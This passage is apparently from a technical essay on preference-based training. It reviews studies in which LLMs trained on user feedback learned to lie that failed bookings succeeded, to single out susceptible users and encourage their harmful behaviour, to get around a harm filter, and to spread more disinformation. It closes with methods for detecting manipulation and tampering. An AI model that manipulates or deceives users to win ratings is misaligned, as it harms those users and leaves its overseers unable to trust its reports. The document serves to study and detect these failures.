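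Training a policy on users' ratings gives it a more direct incentive to influence those users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the others appropriately.

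The same targeting would be hard to detect in a preference game. Suppose the policy gives M to the 2% of users who are susceptible and H to the rest. Its true exploitability is 0.3 for the susceptible users, but its overall win rate against an honest policy is 49.4%. Distinguishing that from 50% would require more than 50,000 comparisons drawn from all users, but only about 20 from susceptible users.

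The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration.

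*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the closest experiment to a preference game. A model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between the two texts in each pair. The model then trained on the majority's choice. One variant of the training also taught it to predict the simulated people's reasons. With that variant, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of social media comparisons against its untrained version, while the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the trained model also won more often. The other four measures of harmful content rose for both models. Real people favoured the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, but this check did not establish whether false claims caused the preference.

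Training on the winner of two samples resembles one step of self-play. If the model imitates the winners exactly, each response's new probability is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y) = 2\,\pi(y)\,\hat P(y\succ\pi).$$

In the game with H and M, this would raise M's share from 1% to 1.4% after one round and above 50% after 14 rounds. El and Zou ran only one round and did not search for an equilibrium.

None of these three experiments trained a policy toward a minimax winner. Wen and colleagues used rewards, Williams and colleagues used ratings of single conversations, and El and Zou imitated the winners of comparisons. The experiments show how imperfect feedback can reward a policy for influencing the judge, but they do not measure whether a preference game would reduce that influence.

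Two of the three also trained on feedback from simulated people, who may be easier or harder to influence than real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. When humans talked to models, sycophancy by either side increased it in the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. The effects found in simulations may therefore differ in size in real conversations.

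### Separating influence from improvement

Developers can check whether an answer misleads people by giving a random sample of judges more time, the sources and a reference solution. An answer that wins 70% of quick comparisons but only 20% of informed ones is misleading people.

Developers need a control group to detect lasting influence on people's judgments. They can randomly assign people to the new policy or an older one, then have both groups compare the same fixed pairs of answers. A difference between the groups shows that the policies affected their judgments differently, but not whether the change was learning or manipulation, so it also helps to examine how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 participants, counts manipulative tactics in the conversations and separately compares changes in beliefs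 and behaviour with those in a control group. Such tactics and changes can occur without each other, since a manipulative tactic may fail and an honest argument may persuade.

To detect tampering, developers can keep the original verdicts where the policy can't reach them and compare them with the records used in training. This check doesn't depend on the quality of the verdicts, so it can also find tampering that favours the better answer.
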